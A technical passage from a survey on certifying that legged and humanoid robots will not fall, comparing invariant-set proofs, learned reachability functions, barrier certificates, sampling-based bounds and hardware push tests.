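In this model, a landing counts only after the standing leg has passed a set angle, so the model leaves out falls caused by the foot scuffing the ground earlier in its swing. Numerical errors in the grid values could also make the region too small or too large.

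### Enclosing a whole step with interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If a is between 1 and 2 and b is between 3 and 4, then ab is between 3 and 8. Applying it to the equations of motion gives bounds that hold for every state in a region.

Madabushi, Harapanahalli and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots*, use it to follow a set of states through one step. They start with an ellipsoid around x*, the state of the regular gait just after an impact. At any later moment, the ellipsoid has the form

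{ x : ‖α(x − x̊)‖ ≤ y }.

The ellipsoid's centre x̊ follows the regular gait, and the matrix α tracks how small deviations stretch and rotate. The size y starts at 1 and changes fast enough to cover everything the linear calculation leaves out. The software finds that rate by bounding the derivatives of f over the whole ellipsoid and using the worst case.

Different states in the ellipsoid land at different times. Let h(x) be positive when the swinging foot is above the ground and zero when it touches. The theorem needs two times, T₁ and a later T₂, that meet these conditions:

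- At T₁, h is positive throughout the ellipsoid.
- At T₂, h is negative throughout the ellipsoid if the smooth motion continues as though the ground were absent, so every state must have landed by then.
- Before T₁, h is increasing wherever it is zero, so the foot is leaving the ground, not landing.
- From T₁ to T₂, h is decreasing wherever it is zero, so every contact is a real landing.

The software then applies the reset map to all the landing states and bounds the largest value of

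‖α₀(Δ(x) − x*)‖,

where α₀ is the initial shape matrix. If this is at most 1, every state lands back inside the starting ellipsoid. The next step begins in the same set, so the walker can repeat the process forever. The set of all states it passes through is forward invariant.

The walker is a point mass on a leg that can change length, while the other leg stays at a fixed length and angle until it lands. The first version of the controller adjusted only the push-off at each landing. Adding a force along the standing leg, with feedback gains tuned by gradient descent, made the invariant set 4.25 times larger. None of 100 simulated 15-step walks that began on the edge of the starting ellipsoid left the invariant set.

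The published calculation includes no disturbances, so it covers different starting states but not pushes or uneven ground. It also advances the ellipsoid in small time steps, and the paper gives no bound on the error this introduces. The method requires coordinates in which the switching surface is flat. Madabushi and colleagues found them for their walker, but such coordinates may not exist for every robot.

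| Study | Walker (four states each) | Disturbances | Computing time | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester and colleagues | Compass gait | None | 17.7 minutes | Taylor approximation, 40 sampled phases |
| Choi and colleagues | Compass gait | Unknown hip torque | About 36 hours | Grid spacing |
| Madabushi and colleagues | Point mass on a telescopic leg | None | 20 seconds | Time steps |

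The times come from different computers and different problems, so they are only a rough guide. None of the controllers was a neural network.

### The cost of each extra dimension

With 50 grid points per axis, a system with four state variables needs 50⁴, or about 6 million, cells. Talele and Byl's five-link biped has twelve independent dimensions, so it would need about 2 × 10²⁰ cells, which would take about 46 billion years to compute at the speed of Choi and colleagues' compass-gait calculation. The 29-joint humanoid has 70 state variables before counting the controller's memory, so it would need about 10¹¹⁹ cells.

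Contacts further increase the computing time, which grows with N² in Borquez and colleagues' grid method for a system with N contact modes. A biped whose feet each have four corners that may or may not touch the ground has 2⁸ = 256 modes, even without distinguishing a gripping foot from a sliding one.

The other two methods avoid a grid but have their own limits. Testing whether a fourth-degree polynomial is a sum of squares means searching for a suitable matrix, which has 15 rows for four variables, 91 for twelve and 2,556 for 70. With 70 variables, the matrix must also match 1.15 million coefficients. Madabushi and colleagues put the practical limit of the sum-of-squares method at about ten state variables.

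An ellipsoid takes much less memory, since its shape matrix has only 4,900 entries in 70 dimensions. However, the interval method checks every combination of extreme values for the uncertain derivatives, which means 16 combinations for four derivatives and about a billion for 30. Looser bounds need fewer combinations, but they make the ellipsoid grow faster and the final test harder to pass.

A simplified model can reduce the dimension. Borquez and colleagues guided a real Unitree Go1 quadruped through an obstacle course using a model with four continuous variables: the torso's position in two directions, its heading and its forward speed. Computing the solution on a grid of 980,000 points took seven hours. The robot could then look up its next command in about a millisecond, and a separate controller moved the legs. They tested both a model-based leg controller and one trained by reinforcement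 learning.

The analysis allows for an empirically estimated velocity error of up to 0.5 m/s between the simplified model and the real robot. As long as the error stays within that limit, the robot should reach the goal without hitting an obstacle. But a robot that falls exceeds the limit, so the analysis assumes the leg controller keeps the robot upright.

### Adding a neural network to the loop

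When a neural network replaces a hand-designed controller, the analyst must also bound the network's output over a set of states. Interval arithmetic can do this because a network is a long series of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, but the bounds may be too loose to use.

Suppose a robot's deviation x is between −1 and 1, and the controller corrects half of it at each cycle, so the next deviation is x + u with u = −0.5x. The true range after one cycle is −0.5 to 0.5. If the analyst calculates that u is between −0.5 and 0.5 and adds that range to the range of x, the result is −1.5 to 1.5. The calculated range grows even though the true range shrinks, because adding the ranges treats u as independent of x.

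A better method keeps the link between the network's input and output by bounding the output with linear functions of the input. If the bounds keep u within 0.1 of −0.5x, the next deviation is between −0.6 and 0.6, which proves that the robot stays within the original range.

The remaining errors compound from one control cycle to the next. At 50 control cycles and two footsteps per second, the controller acts 25 times during each footstep. If each cycle makes the bounds another 10% too wide, they are about 11 times too wide by the end of the step. The one-step test would then succeed only if the robot's real deviations shrank by at least that factor.

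The outputs of Belli and colleagues' humanoid controller would be especially hard to bound, because the controller may select different motion codes for different states in the same set. The bounds have to cover the commands from all of those codes. The controller also uses past readings, so the set has to include recent history as well as the current state.

### Learned safety functions for quadrupeds and humanoids

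Much recent work trains a network to approximate the value function instead of computing it on a grid. For a fixed controller without disturbances, let m(x) be the margin in state x, which is negative if the robot has fallen. The value V(x) is the lowest margin the robot will reach from x onwards, so

V(x) = min{ m(x), V(next state) }.

The network learns from simulated walks by adjusting its estimates until the two sides roughly agree. If each update uses only the next control cycle, information about a fall spreads backwards just one cycle per update. *λ-Reachability* instead uses a random number of cycles, often more than 50, and takes the worst margin among them. The table shows how often the learned functions for a Unitree G1 classified an unsafe state as safe.

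| Test | One cycle ahead, simulation | *λ-Reachability*, simulation | One cycle ahead, real robot | *λ-Reachability*, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance on flat ground | 49.3% | 0.2% | 45.2% | 20.3% |
| Balance on rough ground | 59.7% | 6.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Balance and obstacle avoidance | 60.5% | 6.1% | 72.2% | 30.5% |

Looking further ahead helped a great deal, but on flat ground the error rate was about 100 times higher on the real robot than in simulation. The paper suggests that noisy sensor readings were partly responsible.

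Sun and colleagues' emergency-stop monitor also approximates a reachability calculation. They used a learned monitor because an exact calculation is impractical for a humanoid.

*Continue, Abort, or Fall* (Ju, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to acrobatics. Its networks estimate viability, here the probability that nothing but the robot's feet will touch the ground for the next second. A robot attempting a flip continues while the flip looks viable. Otherwise, it switches to a controller trained to land on its feet or, if that looks unlikely to work, to one trained to fall without damaging its head and hands.

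On held-out simulations of a G1 doing front flips, the predictor detected 91.7% of falls, on average 0.42 seconds ahead, with no false alarms. In a separate test with strong disturbances, the full system reduced the share of attempts in which the head hit the ground from 27.7% to 1.6%. The share of completed flips dropped only from 62.1% to 59.6%.

On a physical LimX Oli humanoid, the predictor correctly classified 13 side flips, five of which failed. Detecting all five failures is encouraging, but assuming independent trials, it shows with 95% confidence only that the predictor misses at most 45% of failures.

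Other learned functions address collisions. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026) trains one from camera images and laser scans to keep a G1 humanoid away from obstacles. The resulting filter changes only the commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning, and leaves balance to the robot's existing controller. Li also describes a learned filter by Lin and colleagues that works with different walking controllers on a quadruped in unfamiliar surroundings.

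A related approach simulates the robot's next moves and overrides the controller if the simulation predicts a violation. Some versions require knowing the viable set, the states from which the robot can still avoid failure. *Shield-Loco* (2026) describes that set as exceedingly hard to characterise for general locomotion.

### Checking a learned function

A learned value function can overestimate or underestimate safety. In *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, Jang and Xiao (2026) warn that when one network has to cover many arrangements of obstacles, it can mistake unsafe states for safe ones in rare arrangements without any sign of the error. They search for counterexamples during training and push the network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi condition, with any errors on the cautious side. Their formulation lets them ignore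 distant obstacles, so they have less space to search. The search space for balance can't be reduced as simply, because the motion of any limb can affect balance.

To turn a learned function V̂ into a proof for a fixed controller, take the set C of states where V̂ is zero or more. The analyst has to show that:

- no state in C is a fallen state;
- from every state in C, under every allowed disturbance, the next state is also in C.

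If both hold, C is forward invariant and the robot can't fall from any state in it. It doesn't matter how the network was trained or how accurate its values are elsewhere.

Training alone can't establish these conditions, because it enforces them only on sampled states. *λ-Reachability* makes the same point about learned barrier functions, a related way of defining a safe set, and notes that they need separate verification. Testing more states can show that exceptions are rare, but rare exceptions still matter. A robot that makes 180,000 control decisions an hour would leave C about twice an hour if it did so on one decision in 100,000.

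A full check would have to enclose V̂, the controller, and the robot's joints and contacts over a set with at least 70 dimensions. None of the humanoid studies described here includes such a check.

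## What probability bounds and worst-case proofs each establish

The rimless wheel is simple enough to analyse with both worst-case and probabilistic methods. A worst-case proof leads to a bound on its failure rate that is about 2,000 times higher than the computed rate. The weakness of a probability bound is that a robot can meet it and still fall every time in some particular situation. Several methods combine features of both approaches.

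### The lowest slope the wheel can tolerate

At each step, the wheel's squared speed becomes ω′² = 0.5ω² + b(γ), where b depends only on the slope γ. If b is positive at every step, the squared speed stays positive and the wheel never stops. For an eight-spoke wheel, b is zero when

1 − cos(22.5° + γ) = 2[1 − cos(22.5° − γ)].

The half-angle formulas turn this into

tan(γ/2) = (√2 − 1)² tan 11.25° ≈ 0.0341,

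so γ ≈ 3.91°. Gravity and spoke length cancel out. Steeper slopes only add speed on the ground that Byl and Tedrake used, so the wheel can roll for ever over any sequence of slopes above 3.91°.

This limit is 4.09° below the mean slope of 8°, or 2.73 standard deviations. A slope falls below it with probability 0.32%, or once in 313 steps on average. The wheel can't stop before it meets such a slope, so it lasts at least 313 steps on average. Steinhardt and Tedrake (2011) make the same calculation in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* and compare it with the computed mean of 643,600 steps, which is about 2,060 times as long. Over 1,000 steps, the worst-case argument allows a failure probability of up to 96%, while the computed rate implies about 0.16%.

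### Why one low slope rarely stops the wheel

In the worst-case argument, every slope below 3.91° counts as a failure, but most of these slopes only slow the wheel. A single slope of 3.5° cuts its speed from 1.21 to 0.81 radians per second. If the next slope is 8°, the speed recovers to 1.03. It takes four 3.5° slopes in a row to stop a wheel rolling at its steady speed.

Applying the return map repeatedly shows how the wheel's speed depends on past slopes:

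ω² = b(γ_n) + b(γ_(n−1))/2 + b(γ_(n−2))/4 + …

Since b is almost a straight-line function of the slope, the wheel stops roughly when a weighted average of recent slopes drops below 3.91°. The latest slope has weight 1/2, the one before it 1/4, and so on. This average has a standard deviation of 1.5°/√3 ≈ 0.87°, compared with 1.5° for a single slope. The same 4.09° shortfall is therefore 4.7 standard deviations instead of 2.7. Its probability is about one in 860,000 instead of one in 313. The slight curve in b accounts for most of the remaining difference from 643,600. The most likely way for the wheel to stop is a slope near 5° followed by one near 2°.

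The worst-case bound has the advantage of holding whether or not the slopes are independent. It requires only the 0.32% chance of a low slope at each step, from which the chance of stopping within n steps is at most 0.0032n. The figure of 643,600 steps depends on independence, and would drop to a few thousand if the slope changed only every third step.

### When a low fall probability hides a certain fall

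Suppose a walking robot falls whenever its left foot lands on the rim of a drain cover, and never otherwise. If one nominal rollout in 200,000 includes such a landing, the robot's fall probability is 5 × 10⁻⁶ per rollout, which meets the target of one fall per 1,000 hours. A certificate for that target would be correct. But the robot could fall more often at a site with a drain cover in a doorway, where its left foot may land on the rim more often than in nominal rollouts.

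Three slopes of 3° in a row stop the wheel. Independent random slopes produce three that low only about once in 12 billion tries, but an adversary who chooses the slopes can produce them every time.

A region with a tiny probability can also be surprisingly large. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, consider conditions drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. If a system fails everywhere inside a smaller ball of radius r, its failure probability is r^d. A bound of ε therefore allows a failure region of radius

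r = ε^(1/d).

For a target of ε = 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ per 30-second rollout, this radius is 0.003 in two dimensions, 0.38 in twelve and 0.85 in seventy. Nearly all of a seventy-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface, so a robot could fail throughout a region 85% as wide as the whole space and still meet the target.

If the safety score is smooth, changing by at most L per unit of distance, sampled results can prove that no violation is larger than g, even in the worst case. The same paper shows that this takes on the order of (L/g)^d samples in d dimensions, which is a trillion when L/g = 10 and d = 12. It also argues that anyone who knows L can often use it to compute a conventional worst-case set instead.

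Experiments on legged robots show that deliberate searches find failures that random disturbances seldom produce. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for sequences of disturbances that harm learned quadruped controllers, and found that even state-of-the-art controllers could fail badly under small, well-chosen disturbances. *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots* (2022) compares three ways of searching for joint torques that reduce a learned controller's reward. Differential evolution, which repeatedly recombines the most harmful candidates, found stronger attacks than random search. A controller with such failures can still have a low fall probability, since the disturbances may be extremely rare under the nominal distribution. A low fall probability is therefore little evidence that a robot is safe against an opponent.

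### Bounding the risk with a barrier function

A barrier function gives a probability bound without sampling rollouts, provided the analyst knows the equations of motion and the distribution of disturbances. It assigns each state x a number B(x) that is never negative and is at least 1 in every fallen state. The analyst then shows that from any upright state, B rises by at most c per step on average:

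E[B(next state)] ≤ B(x) + c.

If the robot starts in state x₀, the chance that it falls within T steps is at most

B(x₀) + cT.

This follows from averaging B over many copies of the robot, each frozen when it falls. After T steps, the average is at most B(x₀) + cT. B is at least 1 for every fallen copy, so the share of fallen copies can't exceed the average.

When c is zero, B is a supermartingale, meaning it doesn't increase on average. Steinhardt and Tedrake allow a positive c because noise keeps disturbing a robot even when it's walking normally. They credit the bound to Kushner's earlier work and contribute a way to search for a good B by computer.

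The rimless wheel has a barrier simple enough to work out by hand:

B = e^(−9.7ω²).

B is 1 when the wheel stops and less than one millionth at the steady speed. Under the return map, its next value is √B × e^(−9.7b(γ)). The exponential factor averages about 0.025 over the random slopes, so the expected next value is about 0.025√B. This exceeds B by at most 0.025²/4, or about 0.00016. Starting from the steady speed, the wheel therefore stops within T steps with probability at most about 0.00016T.

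This bound reaches 50% after about 3,200 steps, compared with 217 for the single-slope bound and about 446,000 for the computed failure rate. The barrier gives a tighter bound than single slopes do because it also depends on the wheel's speed, so a low slope adds little risk when the wheel is rolling fast. The ideal barrier would be the fall probability itself, but computing that is the original problem.

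Steinhardt and Tedrake searched among barriers of the form e^(quadratic) − 1. Their bound reached 50% after 50 steps when they treated the random slope as an extra state variable, and after 12,647 steps when they replaced the slope's effect on the wheel with a straight-line approximation. The longer time isn't strictly a guarantee for the original wheel, because the approximation understates how much speed the wheel loses on low slopes, which puts the lowest tolerable slope at 3.76° instead of 3.91°.

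Steinhardt and Tedrake's bounds were also loose for a pendulum balanced upright by a controller. They proved that, from a fairly large set of starting states, the chance of it tipping more than 30° within an hour was below one in 1,000, while an estimate from a linear model was as low as 10⁻¹⁰. They consider the result close enough for practical purposes because the set of starting states with a good chance of success was nearly the right size. But the difference between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹⁰ matters a great deal for certifying rare falls.

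Steinhardt and Tedrake's method can handle more dimensions than a grid method. For a building with seven heated rooms, one check took 17 seconds, though the search needs several checks. They estimate that an earlier grid method would have taken six or seven hours, and they report solving a similar problem in ten dimensions. However, their equations are polynomials with Gaussian noise, which are very different from the dynamics of a humanoid with a neural network controller and changing foot contacts.

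*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) applies a related result, Freedman's inequality, to a simplified model of a biped that chooses where to place its feet. The paper compares the bound with 5,000 simulated trials, in which failure means hitting a circular obstacle. The model keeps the robot's centre of mass at a fixed height, so it can't represent a collapse.

### Learning a barrier from data

*LUCID* (Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that finds a barrier without equations of motion. The tool uses observed transitions, each a state and the state that followed it, to estimate the average next value of any smooth function of the state. It then writes B as a sum of sine and cosine waves and chooses their amplitudes by linear programming. The linear program enforces the barrier conditions on a fine grid of points, with a safety margin to cover the gaps between them.

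If B is at most η throughout a set of starting states, the system stays safe for T steps with probability at least

1 − (η + cT).

This covers every starting state in the set, whereas a fall count from random starting states bounds only their average risk.

In the paper's simplest example, a system halves its state at each step and adds a little noise. The state starts between −0.5 and 0.5 and becomes unsafe at 0.9 in either direction. LUCID certified a safety probability of 93.07% over 15 steps. This allows a failure probability of almost 7%, though the actual probability is less than one in 10 billion.

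The tool certified lower safety probabilities on harder problems. Over five steps, it certified 63% and 52% for two nonlinear systems with two state variables, using 1,000 samples for each. It certified 54% for a car with a neural network controller overtaking another vehicle, after 94 minutes of computing. In ordinary simulations from selected starting states, these systems were safe about 95% to 100% of the time.

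Casablanca and colleagues state that the certificates for the two nonlinear systems apply only to the behaviour estimated from the data. Covering the true system requires a large enough allowance for estimation error, which would lower the certified probability further. The size of the lattice is another obstacle for legged robots. The car problem used 70 points along each of three dimensions, or 343,000 in total, and twelve dimensions at the same spacing would need about 10²² points. The theory also assumes smooth motion, which foot impacts interrupt.

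### Estimating reachable sets from samples

Scenario optimisation estimates a reachable set by fitting a simple shape around sampled results. Devonport and Arcak (2020), in *Estimating Reachable Sets with Scenario Optimization*, simulate a system N times and find the smallest ellipsoid that contains all the final states. For a system with n state variables, they prove that at most a fraction ε of future runs will end outside the ellipsoid, with confidence 1 − β, if

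N ≥ (1.58/ε) × [ln(1/β) + n(n + 1)/2 + n].

The last two terms add up to the number of parameters needed to describe an ellipsoid. More flexible shapes need more samples because they can fit the observed points too closely. If the ellipsoid's axes must line up with the state variables, 2n replaces those two terms.

Devonport and Arcak tested the method on a simulated leg exoskeleton that helps a person stand up. The model had six state variables, and the person's weight varied by 5%. With ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹, the formula requires 1,510 runs, or 1,036 for aligned ellipsoids. In a new test of about 46,000 runs, the ellipsoids contained more than 99% of the states at each of the three times checked. If such an ellipsoid contains no fallen states, the fall probability at that time is at most ε.

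Certifying rare falls this way takes far more rollouts than counting falls. For a 70-dimensional humanoid and a target of one fall per 1,000 hours, with β = 0.05, the formula requires about 490 million 30-second rollouts for a general ellipsoid and 27 million for an aligned one. Counting falls takes only 360,000 fall-free rollouts, because the tester doesn't have to learn the shape of the reachable set.

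A faster approach is to fit the set with some of the runs and test it with the rest, using the exact binomial bound. The number of test runs then doesn't depend on the dimension. In the 2025 paper, Dietrich and colleagues tried this on a chaotic oscillator with 3,000 runs and β = 10⁻⁹. Using half the runs for each task gave ε = 0.018 in about 15 seconds, while an older method that used all 3,000 runs for both tasks gave 0.035 in 22 minutes. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) also recommends separate test runs when the goal is a tight bound with few assumptions.

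None of these guarantees ensures that the estimated set contains every reachable state. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, ask how many samples it takes to recover the whole set to within a distance r. Let R be the radius of a ball with the same volume as the set of starting states. Even if the motion doesn't spread nearby states apart, the number needed for some systems is at least

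(R/r)ⁿ ln(1/(2β)) / 2^(n+1).

For R/r = 10 and β = 0.05, this is about 720 samples in four dimensions, 280 million in twelve and 10⁴⁹ in seventy. If the motion spreads states apart, the number also grows exponentially with time.

Searching for informative starting states helped in experiments with simulated robot arms, but arms with more state variables still needed a larger increase in samples to reduce the error. Judging by the reported trends, halving the error took about 12 times as many random samples for an arm with four state variables and 65 times as many for one with eight. With the targeted search, the factors were about 7 and 23.

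### Conformal prediction and contraction for a biped

*Probabilistically-Safe Bipedal Navigation over Uncertain Terrain via Conformal Prediction and Contraction Analysis* (Muenprasitivej, Zhao and Chou, 2025) combines a bound on terrain height, derived from samples, with a worst-case argument about the robot's motion. The paper tests this method on the Digit robot in the MuJoCo simulator, using a model-based controller.

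The bound on terrain height comes from conformal prediction. The researchers fitted a height map to 490 measured points and checked its errors at another 210. They sorted those 210 errors and used the one in position 211 × (1 − δ), rounded up, as the limit that covers a new point with probability 1 − δ. For a probability of 99.5%, that is the largest of the 210 errors. This limit averaged about 6 cm. The map's own statistical model would have given 71 cm, although the ground varied in height by only 20 cm.

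Contraction analysis then bounds how far the robot can stray from its planned motion. The controller's corrective torque makes any tracking error shrink exponentially, while height errors within the limit can push the robot away only at a bounded rate. Together, these effects define a tube around the plan that the simplified model can't leave during a step.

The tube guarantee holds with probability 99.5% per step. Muenprasitivej and colleagues treat the steps as independent, so over 20 steps it drops to

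0.995²⁰ ≈ 90.5%.

Adding up the error probabilities gives 90% without assuming that the errors are independent. The per-step guarantee is harder to justify, because conformal prediction covers a location drawn the same way as the calibration points, but the planner chooses where the robot steps.

In the tests, the robot stayed inside the tube on 93.6% of steps on one terrain and 92.4% on another. If steps were independent, it would stay inside for 20 in a row only 21% to 27% of the time. Muenprasitivej and colleagues omitted the difference between the simplified model and the full robot from the tube calculation, which probably explains much of the shortfall. Leaving the tube doesn't mean falling, since the controller can still recover. The simulator applied the corrective torque directly at the robot's centre of mass, whereas a physical robot would have to produce it by moving its limbs.

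The method needs more data as the required probability rises. With 210 calibration points, it can't guarantee much more than 99.5%, because at that level the bound is already the largest observed error. At two footsteps per second, a target of one failure per 1,000 hours allows one failure in 7.2 million steps. Guaranteeing that rate would take about 7.2 million calibration points.

### Assumptions, scaling and typical failures

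| Method | Main assumptions | What it proves | Effect of more dimensions | Effect of rarer falls | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting falls | Independent rollouts from the nominal distribution | Fall probability is at most ε, with confidence 1 − β | None on the number of rollouts | Rollouts grow as 1/ε | A rare condition that always causes a fall is common at the site |
| Worst-case invariant set | Correct equations and limits on every disturbance | No fall within those limits, ever | Grids grow exponentially; other methods grow more slowly but give looser results | No extra trials | The limits are too narrow for the site, or no proof is found |
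| Barrier from equations | Correct equations and disturbance distribution | Upper bound on the chance of a fall within T steps | Demonstrated up to about ten dimensions | No extra trials, but the bound may be far too high | The bound is too loose to be useful |
| Barrier from data | Independent transitions, smooth motion and a large enough error allowance | The same kind of bound, for every state in a starting set | Lattice grows exponentially | Published bounds allow failure probabilities of 7% to 48% | The estimated behaviour differs from the real behaviour |
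| Scenario optimisation | Independent runs and a simple convex shape | At most ε of runs end outside the set, with confidence 1 − β | Runs grow as n², or as n for aligned shapes | Runs grow as 1/ε | The set includes fallen states, or misses a rare group of states |
| Conformal prediction with contraction | Footholds resemble the calibration points, and model error is limited | The robot stays near its plan with probability 1 − δ per step | A simplified model keeps the dimension low | Calibration points grow as 1/δ | Model error pushes the robot out of the tube |

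## From a simulated bound to a physical robot

A certificate computed in simulation bounds the fall probability of the simulated robot. The physical robot may fall more often because the simulator gets friction or motor behaviour slightly wrong, or because it leaves out a hazard. Trials on the physical robot avoid this problem, but few testers can run enough of them to certify that falls are very rare.

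### What a simulator error does to the bound

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. A fall is one such event. If the simulated and real rollout distributions are within η of each other, then

p_real ≤ p_sim + η,

and an (ε, β) certificate from the simulator becomes an (ε + η, β) certificate for the real robot. A claim of at most one fall in a million rollouts therefore needs η to be below one in a million as well.

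A single missing hazard can break this condition. Suppose one real rollout in 10,000 includes a loose rug that always makes the robot fall, and the simulator has no rugs. Even if the simulator is perfect in every other way and gives a correct bound of one in a million, the robot falls in at least one real rollout in 10,000.

Small errors also add up over a rollout. If the distribution of the next state is wrong by at most η₁ at each control cycle, the error over 1,500 cycles (30 seconds at 50 cycles a second) can reach 1,500η₁. To keep the total below one in a million, η₁ must be below about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

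Total variation is stricter than necessary because it counts harmless differences. If a simulator without noise always places a joint a thousandth of a degree from its true position, the distance is 1, the largest possible value, even if the simulated and real robots fall equally often. A bound on relative error is more useful for rare events. If no real rollout is more than c times as likely as it is in the simulator, then p_real ≤ c × p_sim. With c = 3, a simulated bound of one in 3 million gives a real bound of one in a million. But no finite c works if the real robot can fall in a way that the simulator can't produce, as with the rug.

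Vincent and colleagues assume only that the real fall probability exceeds the simulated one by at most η. To tolerate that shift, their bound becomes

ε(η) = the largest q for which P(at most k falls in N rollouts, if the fall probability is q − η) ≥ β.

This is the ordinary binomial bound plus η, and more simulation can shrink only the binomial bound. A value-at-risk bound on the margin still holds under the same kind of shift if the tester replaces τ with τ + η. For τ = 0.999 and η = 0.0005, this doubles the minimum number of rollouts from 2,995 to 5,990. At this τ, no number of rollouts is enough if η is 0.001 or more.

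The tolerant bounds were tested on the simulated Ant by changing how widely its starting states varied and treating the changed simulation as reality. The bounds allowed for shifts of 0, 5, 10 or 15 percentage points. Whenever the actual shift was within the allowance, the bound held at least as often as its confidence level required. The nonzero allowances are thousands of times larger than a certificate for rare falls could tolerate.

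### How much confidence an uncorrected bound loses

A tester who ignores the shift still gets a bound, but it is wrong more often than β. Let k* be the smallest number for which

P(at most k* falls in N rollouts, if the fall probability is p_sim + η) ≥ β.

The bound is too low for the real robot when the simulated test produces fewer than k* falls. Its true error rate is therefore

β_real = P(fewer than k* falls in N rollouts, if the fall probability is p_sim).

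A controller might fall in 0.05% of simulated rollouts and 0.11% of real ones, a shift of 0.06 percentage points. With 2,995 simulated rollouts and β = 0.05, k* is 1, so the bound is below the real fall rate whenever the simulated test has no falls. This happens 22% of the time, which reduces the confidence in the bound for the real robot from 95% to 78%.

The loss is worse for a controller that never falls in simulation. The test then always produces the bound ε = 0.1%, which is wrong every time if the real robot falls in 0.2% of rollouts.

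Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that choosing η "may be challenging". Choosing it from hardware trials alone is as hard as certifying the real robot directly. Showing that the real fall probability is no more than one in a million above the simulated one takes about 3 million fall-free trials on the physical robot, which would make the simulation unnecessary. Fewer trials would be enough only with an additional argument about which simulator errors are possible.

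### What a few dozen hardware trials support

Vincent and colleagues point out that their bounds also apply to repeated trials of a physical robot. By the zero-fall rule, 50 successes in 50 independent trials give an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure probability with 95% confidence, and 100 successes in 100 trials lower that bound to 3.0%.

The hardware trials of Ovinnikov and colleagues show how much the results depend on which failure the tester counts. They compared their risk-guided training method with standard training on ANYmal quadrupeds. In one test, each of two controllers climbed and descended a fixed staircase 50 times at the same commanded speed. In the other, robots walked at 0.7 m/s over a step 25 cm high and 40 cm deep. This test also included a third method, which favours training conditions where the controller is improving fastest. They trained three controllers per method,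 each from a different random seed, and each controller made 100 crossings. People watched recordings and marked every contact between the robot's shanks (lower legs) and the obstacle.

| Test | Training method | Runs with a shank collision | Foot scuffs | Incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, 50 round trips | Standard | 33 | 14 | 1 |
| Stairs, 50 round trips | Risk-guided | 0 | 7 | 0 |
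| Step, 300 crossings | Standard | 77 | 93 | not reported |
| Step, 300 crossings | Learning progress | 87 | 43 | not reported |
| Step, 300 crossings | Risk-guided | 32 | 87 | not reported |

The difference in collisions on the stairs, 33 against 0, is far too large to be due to chance. For the risk-guided controller, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a collision is 5.8% per round trip. The difference in completed runs could easily be due to chance, since the 95% upper bounds on the probability of an incomplete run are 5.8% and 9.1%.

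Ovinnikov and colleagues give no separate count of falls. The one incomplete run ended with the robot stuck on the stairs, which isn't a fall. If the robot didn't fall in any completed run, the risk-guided controller had no falls in 50 round trips, and its fall probability is at most 5.8% per round trip on that staircase. Even if a round trip took five minutes, this bound would be about 700 times the target of one fall per 1,000 hours. The results for the step don't support any bound on falls.

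A low collision count also doesn't imply a low fall count. On the step, the risk-guided controllers had far fewer shank collisions than those trained for learning progress, but twice as many foot scuffs. The training safety cost penalised thigh and shank contacts but not foot contacts, so risk-guided training may have moved some contacts from the shank to the foot.

Retraining with a new seed can produce a noticeably different controller, so a certificate for one controller doesn't cover a retrained one. Across three seeds, the standard controllers averaged 25.7 crossings with a shank collision per 100, with a standard deviation of 9.1 between seeds. If all three were equally good, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 4.4.

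### Hitting Digit with a measured impact

Physical push tests are hard to repeat when people deliver the pushes by hand or with a stick. In their 2023 study of the Digit humanoid, Weng and colleagues used a pneumatic linear impactor, a machine that drives a weight along a straight line with compressed air. Laboratories already used such impactors to study injuries and helmets. The machine came within 0.1 m/s of target speeds from 1.5 to 4.4 m/s.

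The 6.4 kg impactor struck the front of the robot about a metre above the ground while the robot walked in place. Foam protected both surfaces. A loose connection to an overhead rail kept the robot from hitting the floor, so the researchers judged falls from what the operator saw and from the recorded motion.

They tested three controllers: a model-based one, one that combined a learned step planner with model-based tracking, and an older version of the manufacturer's controller. For each controller, they gradually raised the air pressure and stopped after two falls in a row. The tests included 13, 9 and 14 impacts respectively, 36 in all.

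The model-based controller did best overall. It withstood an impact with a momentum of 26.4 kg·m/s, close to the average reported for straight punches by Olympic boxers. The partly learned controller recovered when hit at 3.214 m/s and fell at 3.216 m/s. Harder hits did not always have worse results. The manufacturer's controller fell at 3.89 m/s, recovered at 4.23 m/s and fell again at 4.26 m/s. The moment in the stride when the impactor struck varied between trials, which may explain some of these differences.

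The manufacturer's controller survived a 4.23 m/s hit with a momentum of about 27.1 kg·m/s, more than the model-based controller's best result. The hardest hit survived is therefore a poor way to rank controllers. It is an even poorer basis for a certificate, since one success at a given speed only bounds the fall probability at that speed below 95%, at 95% confidence. The test plan also chose each impact partly from earlier results, so the overall share of falls doesn't estimate the fall probability for any fixed distribution of impacts. To get a bound, a tester could choose one momentum in advance and repeat the impact 50 or 100 times.

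The experiment also exposed a problem with simulated push tests, many of which apply a fixed force for a fixed time. In a real collision, the force depends on how the robot moves while in contact, so a physical test can't reproduce a nominal distribution of forces. The impactor slowed down faster against the manufacturer's controller than against the model-based one, especially in hard hits. Weng and colleagues therefore argue that tests should specify the impactor's momentum, which the tester controls, instead of the force.

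### Matching the simulator to the robot

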